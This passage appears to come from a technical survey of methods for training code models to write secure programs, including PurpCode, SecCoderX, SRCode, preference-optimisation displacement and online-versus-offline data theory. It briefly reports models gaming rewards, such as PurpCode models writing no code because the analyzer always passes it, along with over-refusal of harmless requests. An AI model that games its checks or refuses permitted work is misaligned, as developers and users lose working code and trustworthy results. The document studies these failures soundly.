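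Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) later provided some further evidence on LPO in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*. They trained one copy of each of six coding models toward secure programs and another toward vulnerable ones, using 803 pairs from an older dataset, and compared how the weights had changed. With supervised training, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of +0.58 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where +1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). With LPO, the similarity was negative for four models (from −0.52 for the same Qwen model to −0.73) and close to zero for the two StarCoder2 models.

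Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that LPO isolates security from general coding. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because swapping the two programs in any pairwise loss reverses the direction of the preference update, and they did not run DPO or SimPO for comparison. Their final method, SecVecCoder, adds the secure changes to the original weights and subtracts a multiple of the insecure ones. It raised the share of completions that both worked and were secure by 2.1 to 36.0 points on the CodeGuard+ benchmark.

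### Where LPO lost coding ability

LPO reduces coding performance, as seen in the results for the other models and on the second coding benchmark, MBXP, but not in StarCoder2's HumanEvalX score. Each cell lists figures for the starting model, supervised training on DiSCo, and LPO, in that order.

| Model | Insecure on SecurityEval (%) | HumanEvalX, pass@1 (%) | MBXP, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
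| Phi-2 | 56.0 / 29.3 / 20.9 | 47.0 / 50.5 / 51.3 | 42.8 / 57.5 / 57.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 / 31.1 / 15.6 | 30.4 / 36.5 / 37.2 | 36.1 / 44.3 / 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 / 27.4 / 14.7 | 27.4 / 37.1 / 28.7 | 32.5 / 45.5 / 42.1 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 / 31.6 / 11.4 | 33.2 / 38.2 / 38.9 | 42.1 / 47.5 / 44.9 |

Every LPO model codes better than the model before any of this training, as Hasan and colleagues stress, but the improvement comes mostly from the supervised training on GPT-4o's programs that precedes LPO. Compared with the supervised model, LPO lowered Mistral's HumanEvalX score by 8.4 points, almost everything the model had gained. On MBXP, it lowered CodeLlama's score by 3.5 points, Mistral's by 3.4 and StarCoder2's by 2.6. Phi-2 lost almost nothing, but it also had the smallest security gain from LPO.

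Hasan and colleagues read through the errors and found that the models sometimes made code more complicated for the sake of security. The models added extra try-except blocks and used more elaborate wrapper functions in place of simple calls to libraries with a history of vulnerabilities.

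## How do models learn security from programs they write during training?

ProSec and DiSCo train a model on a fixed set of programs, while online training generates new ones throughout. The policy (the model being trained) writes several programs for each prompt in a batch, and automatic checks score them. An update then makes the higher-scoring programs more likely, and the updated policy writes programs for the next batch. This requires no secure example answers, but the policy must sometimes write a secure program, and the checks must identify it as secure.

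### One training step

Take the user-lookup request again, with five rollouts and two checks. A functional test looks up "alice", and an analyzer searches for injectable queries. The developer can give one point for each check and add them up, or give a single point only to programs that pass both:

| Rollout | Works | Secure | Points added | Advantage | Both required | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
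| Parameterised query | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.58 | 1 | +2.00 |
| Concatenated query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Concatenated query, other variable names | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Concatenated query, misspelled column | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Function that returns nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

If the points for the two checks are added, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.63. The two working but injectable programs and the function that returns nothing all score the mean, so training pushes them neither up nor down. If a program has to pass both checks to earn a reward, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The parameterised query is then pushed up more strongly than when points are added, and the other four programs are all pushed down equally, however close they came to passing. Adding the points rewards partial progress, but it also gives half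 the full score to a function that does nothing. Requiring both checks avoids this, though the model learns nothing from a prompt if no rollout passes both.

GRPO applies each program's advantage to all of its tokens, so `cursor` in the parameterised version gets the same credit as the placeholder `?` that makes it safe. But the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all five programs open with the same line and have similar lengths, the updates from that line nearly cancel, and most of the net change falls where the programs differ.

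Suppose this update and others like it raise the probability of a parameterised query from 20% to 30%. The chance that the next group of five contains at least one rises from 67% to 83%, which gives the model more to learn from. If the probability had started at 1%, only about 5% of groups would contain a secure program, and most of the sampling would be wasted. That is one reason to begin with supervised training, as PurpCode and SRCode do. Once all five rollouts work and are secure, the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

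### PurpCode: learning the rules, then practising

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about security before it writes any code. They built it for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams defend coding models and others attack them, and they won on the defending side. The model therefore has to write secure code and refuse to help with cyberattacks.

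The first stage, rule learning, is supervised. Liu and colleagues give the model a request, general safety rules, and notes on the weaknesses the request tends to provoke, and ask it to reason through them before answering. For a request to load a YAML configuration file, the reasoning should mention improper input validation (CWE-20) and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. They sample eight responses to each of about 32,000 prompts, run automatic checks, and train on one response that passes. The training example includes a short reminder of the guidelines but not the notes on specific weaknesses, so the model has to learn to recall them.

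The second stage is GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, of which 78,000 ask for code that is easy to get wrong. The checks depend on the prompt:

| Prompts | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Security-sensitive coding tasks | 78,000 | CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyzer |
| Ordinary coding problems | 46,000 | unit tests |
| Basic security questions | 11,000 | a language model that flags refusals and other unsuitable answers |
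| Requests for help with attacks | 8,000 | a language model that flags harmful help |

A response earns 1 if it passes every check that applies and 0 otherwise, except that a refusal on a security task earns 0.8. Liu and colleagues reduced the reward for these refusals because, in early runs, the model learned to write no code at all, which the analyzer always passes. They didn't cut it to zero because some requests deserve a refusal, and refusing is better than writing a vulnerable program.

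The discount for refusals, which earn 0.8 instead of 1, only matters when the group also contains a secure program. In a group of four with one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs, the advantages are +1.21 for the secure program, +0.77 for the refusal and −0.99 for each insecure program. In a group with one refusal and three insecure programs, the refusal's advantage is +1.73, the same as a secure program would get in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.8 and 1.

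Running an analyzer inside the training loop is slow, mainly because the analyzer takes a long time to start. Liu and colleagues pack many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project, and can scan thousands in under a minute. Each update of their 14-billion-parameter model still took about ten minutes on a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

### How much of PurpCode's gain came from reinforcement learning?

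Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models before training, after rule learning and after GRPO. CodeLMSec uses prompts designed to draw out vulnerable code, and CodeQL scans the models' output. The red-team row covers 1,000 conversations that rival university teams wrote to attack an earlier, smaller version of PurpCode. The two rows after CWEval test for over-refusal, which is when a model turns down harmless requests. One of these tests, XSCode, counts only answers that contain secure code. The last two rows are ordinary coding benchmarks. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

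| Test | 14B: start | Rules | GRPO | 32B: start | Rules | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Red team, secure | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CWEval (Python), secure and working | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks, answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
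| XSCode, answered securely | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval+, pass@1 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+, pass@1 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |

On the 14B model, GRPO raised scores more than rule learning did on all three tests that measure security alone. On the 32B model, rule learning contributed more on two of them, including 42 of the 66 points gained on CodeLMSec. GRPO's clearest benefit was reducing over-refusal. After rule learning, the 32B model answered only 62.5% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, down from 84.4%. GRPO raised this to 92.7% while making the code more secure. General coding ability hardly changed over the two stages. HumanEval+ scores stayed level or rose slightly, and MBPP+ scores fell by one or two points.

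The CWEval results are less impressive. The scores are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 tasks, so GRPO gained two tasks on the larger model and none on the smaller one. This may be because Liu and colleagues score security tasks for security and ordinary tasks for correctness, so no program has to be both secure and correct to earn full reward. The analyzer scores also slightly overstate the method's gains, because CodeGuru supplied the training reward and then graded CyberSecEval and the red-team conversations. However, the gains are even larger on CodeLMSec, which uses a different analyzer.

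All the security prompts were in Python, but the benefit carried over to other languages. During GRPO, the share of the 32B model's code that was secure on CyberSecEval rose from 53.3% to 83.0% in Java and from 58.1% to 66.1% in C.

These figures show the gain from each stage, but not how much of the GRPO gain came from online training rather than its data, since that stage used more than six times as many security prompts as rule learning. Liu and colleagues didn't report a supervised run on passing answers to the same prompts, which would show how much of the gain needed fresh rollouts. They also left out GRPO without rule learning, because in a preliminary test the starting model's security reasoning wasn't good enough for the reward to reinforce.

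*SecPI* (2026) describes an alternative that requires much less training, supervised training on 1,300 reasoning traces, and reports more reliably secure code than PurpCode within the same model family. However, it starts from models that already reason before they answer, whereas PurpCode also had to teach its models to do this. The result suggests that a good part of PurpCode's training went into getting the model to reason at all.

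### SecCoderX: tasks and a reward model from vulnerability data

SecCoderX, developed by Wu and colleagues, starts from vulnerability detection datasets, which contain real code labeled with its weaknesses but no coding tasks that could have led to it. To create these tasks, the researchers ask Gemini 2.5 Pro which kinds of software project could contain a given piece of code. A routine that concatenates SQL might belong in a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. For each project, Gemini then writes a coding task, in a randomly chosen language, that is likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWE categories and five languages.

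Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on the same kind of data. They had GPT-4.1 write analyses of labelled programs, covering what the code does, which weaknesses might apply and whether each is present. They trained Qwen3-8B on 37,000 examples, then used GRPO to reward it for correct verdicts on further programs. They chose a trained model over a static analyzer because analyzers cover a fixed list of weaknesses, run slowly, and often need code that compiles, which a single function may not.

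Each prompt comes with the CWE it was meant to provoke, and the reward model receives that CWE along with the rollout. This improves the reward model's accuracy because it only has to check for one named flaw. But if that flaw is SQL injection, a program without it can receive the full security reward while containing some other weakness.

SecCoderX has no unit tests for its 24,000 tasks. Instead, the reward compares each rollout with the code that the model wrote for the same prompt before training:

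$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer puts its code in a code block and 0 otherwise. The security term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no sign of the named weakness and 0 if it does. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the rollout's line count is between 30% below and 50% above the earlier program's, −0.5 if the rollout is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The similarity term $r_{\text{ast}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and compares the two programs' syntax trees, which record the code's structure but not its variable names.

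Suppose the earlier program was a 20-line user lookup with a concatenated query. With made-up but plausible similarity values, four rollouts would score as follows:

| Rollout | Lines | $r_{\text{vul}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 | +1.46 |
| Concatenated query, as before | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.35 |
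| Function that returns nothing | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 | −0.68 |
| Parameterised query with input validation | 33 | 2 | −2 | 0.7 | −5.8 | −1.13 |

For the parameterised query, the sum is $1+2+1+2\times1\times1.9=7.8$. In the product term, the empty function's security score of 2 multiplies its length penalty, so the function scores below the injectable original.

The long version with input validation does even worse, although it is the most careful program of the four. Once a program exceeds the length limit, being secure lowers its reward, and so does resembling the original. The injectable program gets a small positive advantage because the group's average is so low. How often this happens depends on how long the fixes are. Wu and colleagues chose the limits because most fixes add only a few lines, but they keep prompts whose earlier program had as few as five lines, and a fix that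 adds three lines to one of those exceeds the limit.

The reward also includes no test of whether the code works. If the earlier program was wrong, the length and similarity terms favour programs that resemble it. Wu and colleagues trained for five passes over the prompts, with ten rollouts per prompt. On CWEval, which runs the code, the ESR of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. The gain was larger on CyberSecEval, from 32.0% to 37.3%, but on that benchmark a language model judged whether the code would work.

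### SRCode: rewards for individual tokens

PurpCode and SecCoderX give each program a single total score. Like SimPO's whole-program loss, this score doesn't single out the tokens that matter for security. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a C program that copies text using `strcpy`, which, unlike `strncpy`, sets no limit on the length. Comparing many rollouts can reveal the token responsible, as in the user-lookup group, but only if the group contains similar programs that differ at that point.

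*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li et al., 2026) gives credit to individual tokens instead. Its system, SRCode, starts with supervised training on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the repairs, and Quan and colleagues checked them with CodeQL and inspected a sample by hand. The model then practises writing secure code under proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO derives from. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in a program, so it doesn't need a group of rollouts for comparison.

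A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, acts as a teacher and reads every rollout. It marks the tokens that implement a security measure and decides whether the program contains a vulnerability. In a program of $L$ tokens, token $j$ receives

$$r_j=r^{\text{orig}}_j+r^{+}_j+r^{-}_j$$

where $r^{\text{orig}}_j$ comes from an ordinary reward model, $r^{+}_j$ is 0.2 if the teacher marked the token and 0 otherwise, and $r^{-}_j$ is an equal share, $r_{\text{global}}/L$, of a penalty for the whole program if it is vulnerable. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty evenly because many vulnerabilities come from something missing, such as a bounds check, so there is no single token to blame.

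PPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each token:

$$A_j=\sum_{l=0}^{L-j-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{j+l},\qquad \delta_j=r_j+\gamma V_{j+1}-V_j$$

$V_j$ is the second network's prediction just before token $j$, so $\delta_j$ measures how much better the result at that token was than predicted. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, control how much credit earlier tokens receive. In the user lookup, the teacher might mark the `?` and the separate `(name,)`. Those tokens would receive the bonus directly, and the tokens before them would receive some of it.

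Quan and colleagues also cap the penalty at 0.2. If the cap applies to the whole program, a vulnerable program with six marked tokens still gains 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 from the two terms together, so the bonus for handling one query carefully can outweigh the penalty for a flaw elsewhere.

### Did online sampling help without the token rewards?

Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different parts of SRCode switched on. The two CWEval columns show the percentage of programs that are both secure and correct, and the other two show the percentage that are secure, whether or not they are correct. A dash means they gave no figure.

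| Training | CWEval, C/C++ | CWEval, Python | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 45.0 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Plain PPO | 26.9 | 45.8 | 84.5 | 65.8 |
| Supervised only | 32.7 | 47.8 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Supervised, then plain PPO | 30.8 | – | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| PPO with token rewards | 34.6 | – | 86.7 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, then PPO with token rewards (SRCode) | 38.5 | 54.2 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

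Sampling from the current policy did little for secure, working code until rewards were assigned at the token level. Plain PPO lowered the C/C++ score by two points and raised the Python score by less than one. That run had no supervised stage, so comparing it directly with SRCode would exaggerate the effect of token rewards. When both runs included the supervised stage, which is a fairer comparison, plain PPO still made the model worse than supervised training alone on all three available tests. Token rewards added 7.7 points on C/C++ with or without the supervised stage, and the supervised stage added 3.9 points to either kind of PPO.

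The differences are small in absolute terms. Each C/C++ score is within a tenth of a point of a multiple of 1/52, which suggests 52 tasks with one counted answer each, although Quan and colleagues describe using 64 samples per task. If so, plain PPO lost one task and SRCode gained five. SRCode also raised the scores of two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by 7.7 points and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 1.9. General coding didn't suffer. The 7B model's score on HumanEval Pro, which requires a program to reuse its own earlier solution, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%, and its score on the similar MBPP Pro stayed at 64.8%.

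In one of the C tasks, the program has to read an array index from a piece of text and return −1 if the index is invalid, without ever shutting down. The model trained with plain PPO checked the index properly, but then printed an error message and exited. SRCode's model made the same check and returned −1. The plain PPO version prevents the out-of-bounds read, but it breaks the specification and would let anyone shut down the program with a bad index.

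The benefit of the token rewards could come from their finer detail, from the knowledge of the 480-billion-parameter teacher model, or from both. The teacher labels each program as vulnerable or not and identifies the secure parts, so switching off the token rewards removes both the detail and the teacher's input. A run that gave the teacher's verdict as one score per program would separate the two explanations, but Quan and colleagues don't include one. They do acknowledge that the training can only be as good as the teacher's knowledge of security.

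The supervised data matters too. SRCode's CodeLMSec score fell from 88.7% to 83.2% without the repair tasks, a bigger drop than leaving out the whole supervised stage caused. Mixing the tasks at random instead of ordering them by difficulty lowered the score by 2.5 points.

A model may be able to act as its own teacher. *SecureVibe* (2026) tries this with coding agents, using a method called hint-guided on-policy self-distillation. The agent works on a task as usual, while the same model with a hint serves as the teacher, and training moves the agent's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token. ProSec also relies on the difference between what a model can do with and without help, but it stores the helped answers in advance. SecureVibe applies the help to whatever the current policy has just written, and it needs no larger model.

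### Rewards from running the code

Running the program is a more direct way to judge both requirements, if someone has written the tests. The reinforcement learning version of *SecureVibe* uses GRPO with a graded scale for each attempt at a task:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch | −1 |
| Patch that can't be applied | −0.75 |
| Patch that fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
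| Patch that passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Patch that passes both | 1 |

The graded scale can give the agent a learning signal even when no patch in a group passes both kinds of test. But at that stage the agent learns to write working but insecure patches. In a group with two such patches and two that fail everything, the insecure patches get an advantage of +1. Training starts to favor secure patches over insecure ones only when both appear in the same group.

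*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also uses partial credit, giving some reward for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing output. It adds a weighted security score from Bandit. The evaluation was small and Bandit flagged nothing in it, so it can't show whether the security score had any effect.

The security tests can also be attacks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) introduces FALCON, which withholds the security reward only if an attack on the program produces an observable violation. FALCON pairs this reward with the share of unit tests passed, and trains on 655 tasks with eight rollouts per prompt. Writing new attacks at every step would take too many resources, so a Qwen3-8B model reads the starting model's solutions and writes a fixed set of attacks for each task before training. The programs are therefore generated online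 but tested against attacks written offline. If the policy switches to a design with a different flaw, the stored attacks may miss it, and the program then receives the full security reward.

Developers of leading models have begun to include security in this kind of training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the developers can check by running the code. Some tasks ask the model to write secure code in situations that invite vulnerabilities, and others ask it to repair vulnerable code. The team says both kinds cover functional correctness as well as security. To get unit tests without human labour, the team has internal models write several candidates and keeps those that agree most. Agreement is reasonable evidence that a test checks ordinary behaviour correctly, but weaker evidence for security,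 because several models can easily overlook the same attack.

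## Why does it matter whose code the model is trained on?

Training on a fixed dataset can only correct the mistakes that appear in it. The policy may make different mistakes, either because another model wrote the programs in the dataset or because training has changed what the policy writes. Researchers call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the policy produces.

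### Three answers to one request

Suppose a model answers the user-lookup request in one of three ways. It writes program A, the concatenated query, 70% of the time, and program B, the parameterised query, 5% of the time. The other 25% of the time it writes program C, which tries to make the input safe by hand:

```python
safe = name.replace("'", "\\'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + safe + "'")
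```

C puts a backslash before every quotation mark. In SQLite, the database that comes with Python, a backslash has no special meaning inside a string, so a visitor who types `' OR 1=1 --` still gets the whole table. The training data has one pair for this prompt, in which B is preferred to A.

Give each program $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, which the model turns into a probability:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}}$$

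For this pair, the DPO gradient raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. A step that moves both by 1 gives these weights before rescaling:

$$A:\ \frac{0.70}{e}\approx0.258\qquad B:\ 0.05\,e\approx0.136\qquad C:\ 0.25$$

The unnormalized probabilities sum to 0.643, so normalizing them gives 40.0% for A, 21.1% for B and 38.9% for C. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. The step helps, since the total share of insecure code (A and C) drops from 95% to 79%. But A loses 30 points and B gains only 16. The other 14 go to C, which does not appear in the preference data.

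With more steps in the same direction, C peaks at 40%, when A and B have 30% each. C falls back to its original 25% only when B reaches 70%.

Online training gives each program a reward $R_k$, here 1 for B and 0 for the others. The average reward $\bar R$ starts at 0.05, and its gradient with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\bar R}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(R_k-\bar R)$$

For C this is $0.25\times(0-0.05)=-0.0125$, so the expected update pushes C's logit down. The policy writes C, the check rejects it, and no one had to put C in a dataset. The last column of this table shows the result of many small updates of this kind, continued until B reaches the same share as after the DPO step:

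| Program | Start | After the DPO step | First online push on the logit | Online, when B reaches 21.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, concatenated | 70.0% | 40.0% | −0.0350 | 51.5% |
| B, parameterised | 5.0% | 21.1% | +0.0475 | 21.1% |
| C, home-made escaping | 25.0% | 38.9% | −0.0125 | 27.4% |

C's share still rises slightly at first, because A's logit falls faster than C's. C's share peaks at about 28% and drops below 25% once B's share reaches about a third.

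A developer training offline could get a similar result by adding a pair that prefers B to C. If the step also lowered C's logit by 1, B would rise to 28% and C would fall to 19%. But the developer would have to know that the model writes C. Sampling from the starting model is a good way to find out, since ten samples would include C 94% of the time. Sampling works less well for a mistake that is rare at first and becomes common during training.

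The example is simplified. A real model has no separate logit for each program, so an update to one program changes others through the shared weights. A and C both end by concatenating a string into the query, so lowering A's probability might well lower C's too. Real programs also have hundreds of tokens, and any probability taken from A would spread over many variants. The online figures average over all possible rollouts, but about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no B and so provide no training signal. The online figures also assume that the check flags C as insecure.

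### When the preferred program loses probability

In the example, B has its own logit, so a DPO step on this pair always makes B more likely. With shared weights, the preferred response can become less likely while the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset.

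A small change to the example shows how this can happen. A language model computes a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each possible next token has a vector of its own, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. Treat the three programs as single tokens with these made-up vectors:

$$W_A=(2,0)\qquad W_B=(2,1)\qquad W_C=(0,3)$$

If the token vectors stay fixed, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_B-W_A=(0,1)$, where the first coordinate is 0 because A and B share it. A step of length 1 raises A's logit by 0, B's by 1 and C's by 3. Starting from the same shares as before, A falls to 12%, B falls from 5% to 2.3%, and C rises to 86%. B has become more likely relative to A, so the DPO loss falls by about as much as you would hope, but the model writes the secure program about half as often.

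Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models trained on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained most.

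Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to something worse, but not when it moves to something equally good, such as a parameterised query with different variable names. Razin and colleagues tested this by training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as preferred, using a reward model to choose between the answers when both or neither were refusals. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

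The models wrote all of these answers themselves, so self-generated data doesn't prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues instead used answers that other models had written and humans had labelled, the preferred answers became more likely. The contrast between the two answers in each pair mattered more than who wrote them.

### Are near-identical programs at risk?

Secure-code pairs often differ by only a few tokens. To see why this could cause trouble, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the secure and insecure programs. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$, which changes the log-probability of the secure program in proportion to

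$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is how much training raises the secure program's likelihood because that program is preferred. The second is how much the likelihood falls because training also makes a similar program less likely. When the two programs are nearly the same, the terms nearly cancel, and small details determine whether the secure program becomes more or less likely.

Razin and colleagues built a score of the same form that is cheaper to compute. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

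$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They ranked chat pairs by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that the preferred responses lost more probability the higher the score. In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the collapse. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented it but raised refusals less.

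Near-identical programs are therefore a plausible case for displacement, but textual similarity alone doesn't reliably predict it. When Razin and colleagues ranked the same chat pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, the ranking didn't predict which pairs caused displacement. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. This should help secure code training, where the fix is usually the longer program, but it would work against ProSec's protective pairs, where the fix is the rejected response.

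*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on test data, where the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still treats displacement as an unsolved weakness of DPO and looks for losses that avoid it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from code in *IterPref*. They had GPT-4o write functions and tests, and put failing functions through up to five rounds of repair. In each of their 59,302 pairs, the preferred function is the repaired version and the rejected one is an earlier version that failed. Their loss rewards every token of the preferred function but penalises only the changed lines of the rejected one, whereas LPO's mask covers both programs.

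Plain DPO lowered the HumanEval score of DeepSeek-Coder-7B from 75.6% to 69.5% and that of CodeQwen1.5-7B from 83.5% to 79.3%, while IterPref raised them to 76.2% and 89.6%. These results are consistent with penalising shared code doing damage, but the evidence is indirect. Benchmark scores don't show whether the preferred functions lost probability, and plain DPO slightly raised both models' scores on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Adding a supervised term to plain DPO didn't prevent the drop on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder's score fell further, to 65.2%. None of these tests measure whether the code is secure, only whether it is correct.

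### How much does the data need to cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason why offline training needs broader data. Their analysis is about preference training in general, and their experiments use chat, summarisation and synthetic data, not code. They start from the objective behind both DPO and the usual form of online training, which is a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

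$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward. In the three-program example, the best policy for this objective would take probability from A and C in proportion to their starting probabilities. With the penalty set so that B reaches 21.1%, A would have 58.1% and C 20.8%. DPO's derivation leads to this same policy, so the 38.9% for C comes from the missing data.

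To measure what is missing, Song and colleagues use a coverage constant $C$. A dataset whose responses follow the distribution $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

In the example, the data is half A and half B, so the ratio is $0.70/0.5=1.4$ for A and $0.05/0.5=0.1$ for B. For C it is $0.25/0$, so no finite constant can bound the ratio.

Global coverage requires one constant that works for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one that works only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Song and colleagues prove that, if global coverage holds, a DPO policy falls short of the best possible $J$ by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward that DPO implicitly learns. For online training with a reward model, the corresponding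 bound is $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

The difference comes from which responses each method uses to measure the policy's drift from the starting model. DPO uses only the responses in the dataset, so its loss does not limit drift on any others. Online training uses responses the policy has just generated. Song and colleagues prove this weakness of DPO with an example of three responses, only two of which the starting model ever generates. A policy can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third, which makes the drift penalty infinite.

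The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Each whole response counts as a single choice, and preferences follow from one underlying reward with a maximum size.
- The learned reward is accurate on average over responses from the starting model, but not necessarily on any particular one.
- The online method's reward model never gives a score larger than some limit $R'$ in either direction, and training finds the best policy for that reward model.
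- The training responses come from the starting model. Code from another source could be worse, because it might leave out programs that the starting model writes all the time, as in the example.

The guarantee for online training is also loose. The theory limits its drift to $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 for rewards up to 1 and $\beta=0.1$. A policy could stay within that limit even if it always wrote a program that the starting model produces about twice in a billion attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be very large. They show that local coverage is enough for online training, but not that it is necessary.

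This theory only partly fits secure-code training. Song and colleagues assume that the online reward model is learned from the same pairs as DPO, so both methods start with the same information. An analyzer or an attack test adds security information that isn't in the pairs, which gives online training an advantage that the theory leaves out. The accuracy of that check on the programs the policy writes then matters more than the variety of programs the pairs cover.

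Shared weights reduce the amount of data that offline training needs. In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers and trained on pairs drawn from only 50 of them. Both DPO and online training learned to favour the best response, even though it was not among the 50. The preferred responses in the data became less likely, which was a useful kind of displacement in this case. When they removed the shared description, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of both good and bad responses outside the data, much as it raised C.

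If the problem is unmeasured drift, a developer could fix part of it without scoring any new responses. Song and colleagues tried this with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and penalises drift on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its drift was 49.0, against 69.0. It still did worse than full online training, so scoring the fresh samples also seems to help. For code, a developer using HyPO would sample programs throughout training but never run the analyzer on them.

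### Testing the explanations

Tang and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on why online training does better, changing only where the responses came from. They trained a large model to stand in for human judgement, then used it to label the pairs and later to judge the trained policies. They compared policies that had drifted equally far from the starting model, because a policy can gain or lose quality just by moving further. At the same drift, the online policies generally won more often on all four chat and summarisation tasks, and their best results were higher, even though only the offline policies had their training settings tuned.

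They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Train offline on everything the online run produced, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena, a set of comparisons between chatbots |
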